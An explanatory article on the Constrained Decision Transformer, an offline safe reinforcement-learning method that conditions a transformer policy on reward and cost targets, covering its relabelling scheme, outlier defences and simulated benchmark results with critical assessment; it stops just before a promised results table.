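# Constrained Decision Transformer for offline safe reinforcement learning

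## Learning to stay within a cost limit from recorded data

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) is a machine-learning method that trains a model to control a system, such as a robot or vehicle, so that it does its job well while keeping the total amount of something undesirable, such as time spent above a certain speed, below a set limit. The model learns entirely from recordings of earlier behaviour. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) presented the method in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Its distinguishing feature is that the limit is an input to the model, so a user can change it each time the system runs without training a new model.

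CDT is a method for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards how to choose actions. A policy is the rule the program learns for choosing actions.

### Reward, cost and the budget

The usual mathematical setting for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once the present state and action are known, and two functions that attach numbers to each step: a reward $r$ and a cost $c$, which is never negative. The record of one episode, with its states, actions, rewards and costs, is a trajectory $\tau$. Summing over the episode gives the reward return $R(\tau)=\sum_t r_t$ and the cost return $C(\tau)=\sum_t c_t$. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

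$$\underset{\pi}{\text{maximise}}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]\quad\text{while keeping}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]\le\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the cost budget. In Ant-Run, one of the simulated tasks that Liu and colleagues use, a walking robot earns reward for running fast between two boundary lines and incurs cost at any step where it crosses a line or exceeds a speed limit. An episode lasts up to 200 steps, and the default budget is 10.

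The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the episodes that the policy $\pi$ produces, so the budget limits the average cost, and any single episode can exceed it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example with a budget of 25. A policy incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within the budget, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of limit a soft constraint, as opposed to a hard constraint, which forbids any violation at any step. Limiting the average is reasonable for a harm like motor wear but poorly suited to one like collisions. In this field's papers, a "safe" policy nearly always means one that satisfies a soft constraint.

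### Why learn from recordings

Reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error, which is a problem when the errors are what one wants to prevent. A method may exceed the cost limit thousands of times during training before it produces a policy that stays within it. Offline learning avoids this by training only on a fixed dataset of recorded trajectories. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, see uses for it in healthcare, education and robotics, and Xu and colleagues see uses in self-driving cars and industrial control. The recordings may well contain accidents, but training causes no new ones.

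An offline learner can't check its estimates by trying actions. Many methods estimate how much future reward each action will bring and then prefer the actions with the highest estimates. When the data contain few examples of an action, its estimate may be far too high, and these methods tend to choose such overestimated actions. An online learner would correct the estimate after trying the action and getting less reward than predicted. Cost estimates can be wrong in the same way, so an action that doesn't appear in the data can seem to have no cost.

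A common precaution is to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, but Xu and colleagues point out that if the data mixes safe and unsafe behaviour, the policy will reproduce some of the unsafe part. Discarding the unsafe trajectories avoids this, but it also discards many high-reward moments the learner could have used. Ideally, the policy would combine the high-reward stretches of risky trajectories with the careful stretches of safe ones.

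### A price on cost, and two objections

The standard way to handle the budget is a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda\ge 0$ that acts as a price per unit of cost. It turns the constrained problem into the search for a balance point of

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]-\kappa\big).$$

Training alternates between updating the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost and updating $\lambda$ in proportion to the estimated cost minus the cost limit. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the estimated cost is above the limit and falls, but never below zero, when it is under the limit.

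This process can be unstable even with fresh data. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) saw cost oscillate or overshoot in most of the simulated environments they tried, and they steadied it using feedback rules from control engineering. Liu and colleagues used the steadied version online to generate the recordings for their experiments. They object only to using the approach offline, for two reasons.

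The first is about bias. Suppose the estimate of a policy's cost return equals the true value plus a constant $b$. The multiplier stops moving when the *estimated* cost equals $\kappa$, so the true cost settles at $\kappa-b$. With a limit of 10 and an estimate that is 3 too low, the true cost is 13. If the estimate is 3 too high, the true cost is 7, and the policy forgoes reward that the limit would have allowed. The same constant error in the reward estimate would not change which policy the learner picks, because it shifts every policy's score equally and training compares rewards only with one another. Cost is sensitive to the error because training compares it with a fixed number.

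This is a good argument, though narrower than it may first appear. It shows that a *uniform* error in reward is harmless, but most errors in offline learning are not uniform. They are largest for unfamiliar actions, so they reorder the policies and do damage on the reward side too. Cost estimation still has an extra way to go wrong, and the same absolute error matters more as the budget shrinks. The objection also depends on how a method uses its cost estimates. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) keeps the multiplier but chooses it from a short list of fixed values with a bandit algorithm, which learns which option works best by trying them repeatedly. This removes the separate step of estimating a policy's cost from old data. The paper reports good results under tight budgets with as few as two values on the list.

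The second objection is that $\kappa$ has to stay fixed throughout training. If it changes, the multiplier has to keep adjusting to a new limit and training may diverge, so each new limit requires a new training run. This is inconvenient because a stricter limit usually lowers performance, and an operator may want to choose the trade-off at deployment. The objection was a fair description of the field in 2023 and still holds reasonably well. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that most offline methods train for one threshold chosen beforehand, and Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, restate both objections almost unchanged.

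Earlier methods that estimate values fixed the budget $\kappa$, but value estimation does not require this. Within months, *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from a group that overlaps with CDT's, introduced value estimates that cover budgets absent from training. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) later made both the policy and its value estimates depend on the budget in the offline setting.

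### Asking for an outcome

CDT instead builds on a method that does not account for cost. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treated offline reinforcement learning as a prediction problem of the kind that language models solve. The method labels each step of a recorded trajectory with its return-to-go, the total reward collected from that step to the end of the episode. It then trains a transformer, the neural network design behind language models, to predict the recorded action from the recent returns-to-go, states and earlier actions. This is supervised learning, with a loss that measures the gap between the predicted and recorded actions, so it does not rely on an estimate of future value that could be wrong.

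When the network is used, future rewards are not yet known, so the user requests a value for the first return-to-go. If the user requests 80, the network outputs an action like those that preceded a return of 80 in the data. If that action yields a reward of 3, the request for the next step becomes 77, and so on until the episode ends. In the 2021 experiments, the return achieved closely followed the return requested.

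If a policy can be conditioned on a target reward, perhaps it can be conditioned on a target cost as well, which would be useful for safety because changing the cost limit would only require changing an input. The cost labels would also be exact, since the cost of a recorded trajectory is a sum. But exact labels do not guarantee that the policy's behaviour will match the target when it runs.

*SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar method in January 2023, some weeks before CDT. SaFormer gives the transformer two extra inputs, the cost limit for the episode and how much of it remains at the current step. The transformer uses these to generate a batch of possible reward targets and a candidate action for each. A second network, the critic, predicts the cost that each candidate would lead to. The program discards every candidate whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining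 limit, then executes the remaining candidate with the highest reward target.

The first experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a limit on the total torque at its joints. Four limits were set for each of three datasets, and the policy met 11 of the 12 without retraining when the limit changed. It missed the strictest limit on the smallest dataset, with a measured cost of 4,203 against a limit of 3,928. The test was easier than this score suggests, because the four limits on one dataset ranged only from 4,490 to 4,526, a difference of less than one per cent. Meeting all four is therefore weak evidence that the policy can adapt to different limits. In a second, more informative experiment, the policy ran without the critic and broke the limit in six of nine cases across three robots. Conditioning on cost brought the policy near the limit, but keeping it below depended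 largely on the filter.

Liu and colleagues describe CDT as, to the best of their knowledge, the first successful offline method that adapts to new safety limits after training without solving a constrained optimisation. They do not cite SaFormer, which appears to have already done this, using one model per dataset for several limits and no multiplier. SaFormer had also been presented as the first use of sequence modelling in offline safe learning. The omission may only mean that the two groups were working in parallel. Later papers have tended to credit CDT. For instance, *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists methods with fixed thresholds and names CDT as the exception. This is evidence of CDT's influence, but not that it came first. A more modest claim does hold up, which is that CDT tries to make the policy itself safe during training,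 without a critic to veto actions. It does this chiefly by relabelling, which means copying good trajectories into the data under altered requests, and it reports results on five tasks with three types of robot.

### How hard is a given dataset?

A budget may be painful or irrelevant depending on what the recordings contain. To describe this, Liu and colleagues define three functions of a dataset $\mathcal{T}$ and a budget $\kappa$:

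$$\mathrm{PF}(\kappa)=\max_{C(\tau)\le\kappa}R(\tau),\qquad \mathrm{IPF}(\kappa)=\max_{C(\tau)\ge\kappa}R(\tau),\qquad \mathrm{RF}(\kappa)=\max_{C(\tau)=\kappa}R(\tau),$$

with $\tau$ ranging over the trajectories in $\mathcal{T}$. The Pareto frontier PF is the best recorded reward within the budget. The inverse Pareto frontier IPF is the best at or beyond it. The reward frontier RF is the best at exactly that cost, and it has a value only where some trajectory has that cost.

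A toy dataset of four trajectories illustrates the differences. The trajectories, written as (cost return, reward return), are A (5, 60), B (10, 75), C (20, 90) and D (30, 95).

| Budget κ | Pareto frontier | Inverse Pareto frontier | Reward frontier | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 95 | 60 | −35 |
| 10 | 75 | 95 | 75 | −20 |
| 15 | 75 | 95 | none | −20 |
| 30 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 |

At a cost limit of 10, only A and B are within the limit, so the Pareto frontier is 75. The frontier is also the natural benchmark for a policy that takes $\kappa$ as an input. The policy should do at least as well as the best trajectory within the limit, assuming, as the authors state openly, that some policy can reliably reproduce every trajectory in the data. The reward frontier separates requests that the data support from requests that they don't. For example, trajectory B has cost 10 and reward 75,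 but no recorded trajectory has cost 10 and reward 90, so a model that receives that request has to miss either the cost or the reward.

The last column is the gap between the two Pareto frontiers. A dataset is "ε-reducible" at budget $\kappa$ if $\mathrm{PF}(\kappa)=\mathrm{IPF}(\kappa)+\varepsilon$. In the toy case at a budget of 10, ε is 75 − 95 = −20. The best trajectory overall is 20 points better than the best one within budget, so a learner that only maximizes reward will end up imitating D. If ε is positive, the most rewarding behaviour is already within budget, and the problem *reduces* to ordinary offline learning with no constraint. "Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning" conjectures that the smaller ε is, the harder it is to find the best policy. At a budget of 10, all five of the paper's datasets have a negative ε. As a fraction of the highest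 return in each dataset, ε ranges from −0.005 for Car-Run, where a simple wheeled robot can go fast without breaking the rules, to −0.281 for Drone-Run.

"Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning" notes two limitations of ε. Its values are comparable only within one task, so those figures do not prove that Drone-Run is harder than Car-Run. The measure also fails on noisy data or in very random environments, where a single lucky trajectory with high reward and low cost can raise the Pareto frontier above what any policy achieves on average. This second limitation is serious because the cost limit applies to an average.

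To test the conjecture, they deleted the high-reward trajectories that exceeded the budget from the Ant-Run and Drone-Run datasets. This raised the scaled ε from −0.040 to 0.189 on Ant-Run and from −0.281 to 0.102 on Drone-Run. They then trained three offline methods that ignore cost on both the original and reduced datasets. These were the original Decision Transformer, BCQ and BEAR. BCQ and BEAR estimate values while staying near the recorded actions. The table gives normalised cost, which is the measured cost return divided by the budget, so a value above 1 is over budget.

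| Method | Ant-Run, full | Ant-Run, pruned | Drone-Run, full | Drone-Run, pruned | Average, full | Average, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 2.47 | 0.91 | 4.69 | 1.03 | 3.58 | 0.97 |
| BCQ | 5.39 | 1.19 | 3.01 | 0.51 | 4.20 | 0.85 |
| BEAR | 1.69 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.28 |

Cost fell in all six comparisons, mostly by a wide margin, and every average ended below 1. This is weaker evidence for the conjecture than Liu and colleagues claim, because deleting costly trajectories raises ε but also leaves fewer costly actions to imitate, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. A sharper test would change ε while holding constant the share of data that exceeds the cost limit. There are also exceptions in the table, where BEAR stayed within the limit on the full Drone-Run data despite the very negative ε, and BCQ still exceeded it on the pruned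 Ant-Run data. The experiment does show that a method that ignores cost can behave safely when the most rewarding examples happen to be safe.

Pruning might therefore be an easy substitute for a constrained method, but it works for only one budget at a time. Pruning the toy dataset for a budget of 10 removes C and D, and a user with a budget of 30 would want the policy to copy D.

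## How the model is trained and run

CDT keeps most of the Decision Transformer's design and adds a cost-to-go to each step. Each step of a recorded trajectory enters the network as four items: the return-to-go $R_t$, the cost-to-go $C_t$, the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. To predict $a_t$, the network takes the last $K$ steps as input, with only $a_t$ missing. Liu and colleagues set $K$ to 10, while their episodes last between 100 and 300 steps, so for most of an episode the input doesn't include the opening steps. When the model runs, only the return-to-go and cost-to-go carry information about the reward and cost accumulated before the current window.

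### A distribution over actions

The original Decision Transformer outputs one action. CDT outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions,

$$\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_t)=\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(o_t),\,\Sigma_\theta(o_t)\big),$$

where $o_t$ stands for the inputs just described, $\theta$ for the network's weights, $\mu$ for the mean and $\Sigma$ for the covariance, which sets the spread. The executed action is a random draw from this distribution. Training minimises

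$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o)-\lambda H[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)]\big].$$

The first term is the negative log-likelihood, which is small when the distribution gives high probability to the recorded action. $H$ is the Shannon entropy, a measure of spread, and $\lambda\ge 0$ sets how much training favours a wide distribution. This $\lambda$ is not the Lagrange multiplier, which uses the same letter. Reward and cost enter the loss only as inputs to the network, so anything the network learns about staying within a budget comes from imitating actions that preceded low costs.

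A one-dimensional case shows the effect of λ. If the squared error of the predicted mean averages $m$ and the predicted variance is $\sigma^2$, the loss is, up to a constant, $m/(2\sigma^2)+(1-\lambda)\log\sigma$, which is smallest at $\sigma^2=m/(1-\lambda)$. With λ at 0.1, the variance is 11 per cent larger than at λ = 0, and the best mean is unchanged. With λ at 1 or more, the variance would grow without limit. The paper's table of settings gives no value for λ. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025), a paper on controlling fluids and fusion plasmas that ran the official CDT code for comparison, lists a "target entropy" equal to minus the number of action dimensions, which suggests that the code adjusts λ during training to move the spread towards a set level.

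The network is small compared with language models. It has 3 layers, 8 attention heads (parallel units that each weigh the earlier steps differently) and an embedding of 128 numbers for each input item. Training runs for 100,000 gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, and each step uses a batch of 2,048 windows cut from random points in the recordings. Liu and colleagues use the same settings for all five tasks. This is a strength of the method, because tuning the settings for each task would normally require trying out the resulting policies, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

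### Why draw the action at random?

Liu and colleagues add randomness to the controller mainly because a deterministic policy can settle on a bad action that never appears in the data and then take it every time. A random policy is also easier to improve later through further trial and error, and the entropy term may keep the network from fitting the training data too closely.

"Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning" uses an example to show how a stochastic policy can have a lower expected cost than a deterministic one. Three actions are available in one state, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and costs of 0, 0 and 10, but the training data contain only the first two. Because reward rises across the recorded actions while cost stays at zero, a learner might wrongly extrapolate that the third action is safe and the most rewarding. A deterministic policy would then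 always take it, at an expected cost of 10. A policy that chooses actions in proportion to their rewards would take it with probability 3/6, for an expected cost of 5.

Liu and colleagues call this explanation a conjecture, and the example gives it little support because the result depends on the chosen numbers. Suppose the third action has a cost of 0 and the other two have a cost of 10 each. The deterministic policy then has a cost of 0, and the random one has an expected cost of (1/6 + 2/6) × 10 = 5. Randomness therefore halves the cost when the favoured action is the dangerous one, but raises it when the favoured action is safe.

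The example also describes a learner that ranks actions by estimated reward and cost, which CDT does not do. A closer illustration is a car approaching an obstacle, where half the recorded drivers steered left (−1) and half steered right (+1). A deterministic network that minimises squared error outputs the average, 0, and hits the obstacle. A Gaussian fitted to the same data has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 48 per cent of its draws fall within 0.5 of a recorded action, and about 38 per cent fall within 0.5 of zero. That is better than hitting the obstacle every time, but its most likely action still hits the obstacle. Experiments give stronger support for the random policy, since cost rose on every task when Liu and colleagues made the policy deterministic.

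### Requests the data cannot satisfy

A user has to supply a target reward and a target cost, and most pairs a user might enter are impossible because they lie above the reward frontier. The model then has to miss one of the two targets, and plain training doesn't determine which, because such pairs never occur in the training data. Liu and colleagues say the policy's behavior is hard to predict even when the target reward is only slightly above the frontier.

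Users normally ask for an infeasible pair of targets. According to *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they typically set the reward target to the highest return in the dataset and the cost target to the safety threshold. In the toy dataset from the previous section, whose trajectories are A (cost 5, reward 60), B (10, 75), C (20, 90) and D (30, 95), those two targets are impossible to meet together at any budget below 30. Users could look for a feasible pair by hand, but Hu and colleagues say that tuning these inputs takes extensive trial and error.

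CDT addresses this by adding impossible requests to the training data, each paired with behaviour that respects the budget. This relabelling happens once, before training. It takes as inputs the dataset, a number of copies $N$ and a maximum reward to request $r_{\max}$, and works as follows.

1. Find the lowest and highest cost returns in the dataset.
2. Draw a cost target κ uniformly between them.
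3. Draw a reward target ρ uniformly between the reward frontier at κ and $r_{\max}$. The pair (ρ, κ) is now a request that the data can't satisfy.
4. Find $\tau^*$, the trajectory with the highest reward among those whose cost return is at most κ.
5. Copy $\tau^*$, adding $\rho-R(\tau^*)$ to every return-to-go and $\kappa-C(\tau^*)$ to every cost-to-go. Leave the states and actions alone.
6. Add the copy to the dataset, and go back to step 2 until there are $N$ copies.

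For the request with a reward of 90 and a cost of 12, the algorithm copies B, because only A and B have a cost of 12 or less and B has the higher reward. It then adds 90 − 75 = 15 to every return-to-go in the copy and 12 − 10 = 2 to every cost-to-go. At the point in the recording where B has earned 40 at a cost of 6, the return-to-go rises from 35 to 50 and the cost-to-go from 4 to 6.

| Point in the episode | B as recorded (return-to-go, cost-to-go) | Relabelled copy |
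|---|---|---|
| Start | 75, 10 | 90, 12 |
| After earning 40 at a cost of 6 | 35, 4 | 50, 6 |
| After the last step | 0, 0 | 15, 2 |

The copy ends with 15 of the requested reward unearned and 2 of the allowance unused. The constant shift makes the training inputs match those the model would receive in use if a user requested (90, 12) and the policy repeated B's actions, because the running totals would start at the request and fall as the policy earned reward and used up the allowance.

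Relabelling also changes what the cost input means. In the original trajectories, the cost-to-go is the exact cost that followed, so a network trained on them learns to match a target cost. In the relabelled copies, the cost-to-go is at least as large as the cost that followed, which makes it closer to a limit. The network trains on both kinds of example, but the relabelled ones always come with a reward target higher than the trajectory earned.

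The model learns to prioritize cost by imitation, and may do so imprecisely near the cost limits where the behavior it should copy changes. If asked for a reward of 92 at a cost of 20, it should copy C, but at a cost of 19 it should copy B. A neural network's output tends to vary smoothly with its inputs, so at a cost limit of 19 the model could well produce actions between B's and C's and exceed the limit.

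### A gap in the printed algorithm

Step 3 has a problem because the reward frontier has values only at recorded costs, while step 2 draws κ from a continuous range. No toy trajectory costs exactly 12, so the frontier has no value there and ρ has no lower limit. The same problem occurs in all five of the paper's tasks, where each step costs either 0 or 1. Every recorded cost return is therefore a whole number, and a continuous draw will almost never match a recorded value.

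The released code is part of OSRL, a public collection of offline safe learning methods. According to *From Uncertain to Safe*, it fits a polynomial to the Pareto frontier and uses the curve to find conflicting pairs. A polynomial has a value at every cost, which closes the gap, but it also adds an approximation that the printed algorithm doesn't have. *From Uncertain to Safe* used polynomials of degree 4 in three of its four configurations and degree 0 in the other. A degree-0 polynomial is a constant, and a least-squares fit to the toy frontier would put it at 80, the average of the four rewards. A reward of 70 at a cost of 5 is impossible, since A earns only 60, but it lies below that line, so it would never enter the training data as a conflicting pair.

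The simplest repair would be to use the Pareto frontier itself as the lower limit, since it has a value at every budget from the lowest-cost trajectory upward. At a budget of 12, that value is 75. This would also fix a smaller problem. Liu and colleagues report that the reward frontier in their datasets doesn't rise steadily with cost, because the number of samples is limited. Suppose the toy data also held a poor trajectory with cost 15 and reward 50. The printed rule would then treat a request for a reward of 60 at a cost of 15 as impossible and pair it with B, which has a reward of 75 at a lower cost. This does no harm, since the user gets more than they asked for, but the requested reward and cost were never in conflict.

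A more practical complaint is that step 2 spreads the copies' cost targets evenly over the whole recorded range, which runs from 5 to 30 in the toy data. Someone who cares only about budgets up to 10 gets just a fifth of the copies in that range. *From Uncertain to Safe* blames this for CDT's weak results on a fluid-control task, where the recordings covered a broad range of costs and the desired costs fell in a narrow one. The explanation is plausible, but the paper was promoting a rival method and didn't test the explanation by moving the copies. Drawing κ from the range of interest would be easy to try. The paper's settings fixed the amount of relabelled data at 30 per cent.

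### Lucky recordings

Step 4 always picks the best trajectory within the budget, so it is sensitive to a single misleading one. If the toy data also included a trajectory with cost 8 and reward 96, produced by a poor policy that got lucky, step 4 would choose it for every κ from 8 to 30. About 88 per cent of the copies would then teach the network to imitate it, even though repeating its actions would usually bring a worse result.

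Liu and colleagues use two protections. The first replaces the single best trajectory with a random choice among its neighbours. If the frontier point has returns $(r_p,c_p)$ and a nearby trajectory has returns $(r',c')$, the probability of choosing that trajectory is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\lVert(r_p,c_p)-(r',c')\rVert_2+\beta},$$

where β is a positive constant. With β = 1 and one neighbour at a distance of 4, the weights are 1 and 1/5, so the algorithm picks the frontier trajectory five times out of six. This also adds variety to the copies. It dilutes an outlier without removing it, and in the authors' own illustration some requests still ended up paired with outliers.

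The second protection is a density filter. It divides the plane of cost and reward returns into a grid, counts the trajectories in each cell and deletes those in sparsely filled cells. This tends to remove lucky trajectories because they are rare, but it can also remove excellent trajectories that are rare, since the filter uses only counts. In the paper's illustration, it removed the outliers along with some normal trajectories.

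To test the protections, Liu and colleagues selected between 0.1 and 2 per cent of the Drone-Run recordings, all of them high-cost trajectories, and rewrote their cost returns to be below the budget. They then trained CDT with each protection. The table gives the cost, normalised so that the budget is 1.

| Share of outliers | Sampling near the frontier | Density filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
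| 0.4% | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| 1.0% | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 1.5% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 2.0% | 0.86 | 1.32 |

Nine of the ten results are within budget, and the normalised reward stayed between 58.8 and 68.1, against 63.6 on clean data. The five density-filter costs average 0.90, not the 0.76 printed in the paper. The results appear to favour sampling near the frontier, but the experiment has no run with outliers and neither protection, so we can't tell how much damage the outliers would have done or how much of it the protections prevented. The numbers are also noisy. With sampling, the cost at 1 per cent outliers was 0.31, well below CDT's 0.58 on clean data, yet corrupting the recordings is unlikely to have made the drone safer. Each figure averages three training runs of 20 episodes, so differences of this size may mean little.

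Liu and colleagues suggest two further defences but do not test them. One is to estimate how probable each recorded sequence of states was and discard the least probable. The other is to reject any frontier trajectory that accounts for too large a share of the copies, such as 80 out of 100, which would remove the lucky recording in the toy example. They acknowledge that relabelling may still fail on extremely noisy data.

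### Running the trained model

The trained model runs in the same loop as the Decision Transformer, with a cost target alongside the reward target. At each step the program draws an action from the network's distribution, executes it and subtracts the observed reward and cost,

$$R_{t+1}=R_t-r_t,\qquad C_{t+1}=C_t-c_t,$$

before it draws the next action. A request of (80, 10) becomes (75, 9) after an action that earns 5 and incurs a cost of 1.

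CDT is quick to run because each action needs only one pass through a small network, although Liu and colleagues list the transformer's demand for computing resources as a limitation. On a control problem based on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, *From Uncertain to Safe* recorded a running time of about 5 seconds for CDT, the shortest of seven methods. TREBI, which generates whole trajectories under a safety budget, took more than 13 minutes.

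The loop depends on immediate readings of reward and cost, another limitation that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A simulator supplies both at every step, but a real machine may not. If the cost is motor wear that shows up only at the next inspection, the program cannot subtract it during the episode, so the network keeps acting on a cost allowance that is too large.

Even with perfect readings, the subtraction only changes the network's input. CDT has no counterpart to SaFormer's critic, so it executes whatever action it draws, even after the budget is used up. If the cost-to-go has reached 0 and the next action incurs a cost of 1, the input becomes −1. That value never appears in the recordings, because costs are never negative, or in the copies that the printed algorithm makes, because it only raises the cost-to-go. The network is then working outside its training data when caution matters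 most.

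## How well it kept to the budget in simulation

CDT stayed within its budget on all five simulated tasks in the first experiments. It did so on 21 of the 38 tasks in a benchmark that its developers and some colleagues published later in 2023.

### The five original tasks

The five tasks come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, a public set of simulated robots. Three are Run tasks for a car, a drone and a walking robot, with the boundary lines and speed limit described earlier for Ant-Run. The other two are Circle tasks, in which a car or a drone earns reward for moving clockwise around a circle and incurs a cost of 1 at every step outside a safe strip. The strip is narrower than the circle, so the most rewarding path runs partly out of bounds. Liu and colleagues set the budget at 10 and averaged each score over three training runs with different random seeds and 20 test episodes each.

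The recordings came from an online agent whose cost limit rose during training from 5 (10 for Drone-Circle) to 80. Liu and colleagues divided the plane of cost and reward returns into a grid and kept a fixed number of trajectories from each cell. The data therefore cover a wide range of costs fairly evenly, which helps a method that takes the budget as an input. Logs from a working machine would more likely cluster around its usual operation.

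Four of the rival methods train for one fixed budget. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a Lagrange multiplier to BCQ and BEAR, CPQ comes from Xu and colleagues, and COptiDICE reweights the recorded data to resemble what a new policy would encounter. The others are a Decision Transformer with an added cost input and several versions of behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded actions.

| Method | Average reward | Average normalised cost | Tasks within budget |
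|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 82.99 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Cloning, safe trajectories only | 71.04 | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |
| Cloning, all trajectories | 78.80 | 1.03 | 3 of 5 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost input | 86.37 | 4.42 | 0 of 5 |
| BCQ-Lag | 79.47 | 2.67 | 0 of 5 |
| BEAR-Lag | 59.44 | 1.20 | 2 of 5 |
| CPQ | 75.92 | 2.84 | 3 of 5 |
| COptiDICE | 50.72 | 2.96 | 2 of 5 |

The most important comparison is with safe-only cloning, the only other method that kept to the budget on every task. CDT earned about 12 points more reward on average. Just over half of that gain comes from Drone-Run, where CDT scored 63.64 and cloning scored 32.73. On Car-Run, the gap was less than two points.

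Liu and colleagues take this gain as evidence that CDT does more than copy its data. To support this, they also separately cloned all the trajectories, only the high-cost ones, those near the Pareto frontier and those near the budget, and none of these versions met the budget on all five tasks. But they left out the most obvious selection, the highest-reward trajectories within the budget, which relabelling teaches CDT to imitate. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the transformer and how much from picking better examples to copy.

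### Which parts of the method matter

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of CDT one at a time. Without relabelling, the average cost rose from 0.72 to 1.54 and all five tasks went over budget, while reward rose by only two points. Without the entropy term, the average cost rose to only 0.74, although Car-Circle went over budget at 1.07. A deterministic policy had an average cost of 4.55, but this figure is misleading because Car-Run had a cost of 17.53 while the other four tasks averaged 1.30.

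The Decision Transformer with a cost input has neither relabelling nor the random policy, so it completes a two-by-two comparison of those features. The table separates Car-Run from the other tasks.

| Version | Normalised cost, average of four tasks | Normalised cost, Car-Run |
|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 2.57 | 11.83 |
| Relabelling only | 1.30 | 17.53 |
| Random policy only | 1.45 | 1.89 |
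| Both (CDT) | 0.79 | 0.45 |

On the other four tasks, each technique cuts the cost by 40 to 50 per cent, with or without the other. The cost falls below the budget only when both are used. This supports the design better than the overall averages do.

The results were different on Car-Run, where the deterministic policy had a normalised cost of 17.53. With a budget of 10, this means the car broke a rule in about 175 of the episode's 200 steps. Its reward was 101.52, where 100 is the best recording in the dataset. The policy therefore went far over the limit for a point or two of extra reward, even though these data have almost no conflict between reward and cost by the ε measure. Relabelling did not prevent this, but the stochastic policy mostly did.

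### Changing the targets

The results so far are for a single budget. Liu and colleagues also tested CDT with different cost targets while holding the reward target fixed. The measured cost rose with the cost target but stayed below it, and levelled off once the target passed the highest cost in the recordings.

The paper compared CDT with a behavior-cloning network that receives the current state and the episode's cost return. The cloning network adapted to different cost budgets to some extent within the range recorded in the dataset. Beyond that range, its cost rose sharply on Car-Run and its reward fell sharply on the other tasks.

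This is the most direct evidence that one trained model can serve several budgets. Liu and colleagues also count the levelling-off as safe extrapolation, correctly, but the test is not very demanding, because a policy can meet a budget higher than every recorded cost by repeating recorded behaviour. Keeping to a budget below nearly all the recorded costs would be harder, because there would be little safe behaviour to imitate.

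A second test fixed the cost target and raised the reward target. The reward achieved rose at first and then levelled off. Without relabelling, the cost kept climbing and eventually passed the budget. Relabelling is designed to prevent this, and on these tasks it kept the cost below the budget even when the reward target was very high. Liu and colleagues still list badly chosen targets among the factors that can harm CDT's performance.

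### The 38-task benchmark

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DSRL, which has since become a standard test for offline safe learning. It contains more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks in three simulators:

- SafetyGymnasium has 21 tasks. In 16 of them, a simple robot called Point or Car has to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or move in circles, at two levels of difficulty. The other five reward simulated animals and walkers for moving forward under a speed limit.
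- BulletSafetyGym has eight Run and Circle tasks, including versions of the original five.
- MetaDrive has nine driving tasks, which combine three kinds of road with three densities of traffic. Collisions and leaving the road both incur cost.

All seven people who wrote the CDT paper are among DSRL's eleven authors, so they were well placed to run CDT properly but also had an interest in how well it performed.

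Each task has three budgets: 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. A method's score on a task is its normalised cost averaged over the three budgets, with three seeds and 20 episodes. The average is meant to favour methods that can handle a range of budgets, but it can hide a breach of the strictest one.

A DSRL score below 1 is weak evidence that a policy follows its budget, because the score averages normalised costs across budgets of 10, 20 and 40. A policy that ignored the budget and always incurred a cost of 17 would have normalised costs of 1.70, 0.85 and 0.43. These average 0.99, so the policy would count as safe even though it exceeded the strictest budget by 70 per cent. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that CDT often broke the limit, especially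 at smaller budgets, where the average is least informative. Publishing separate results for each budget would help, and *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for its own method.

The table gives the published averages, with reward now on a scale from 0 to 1.

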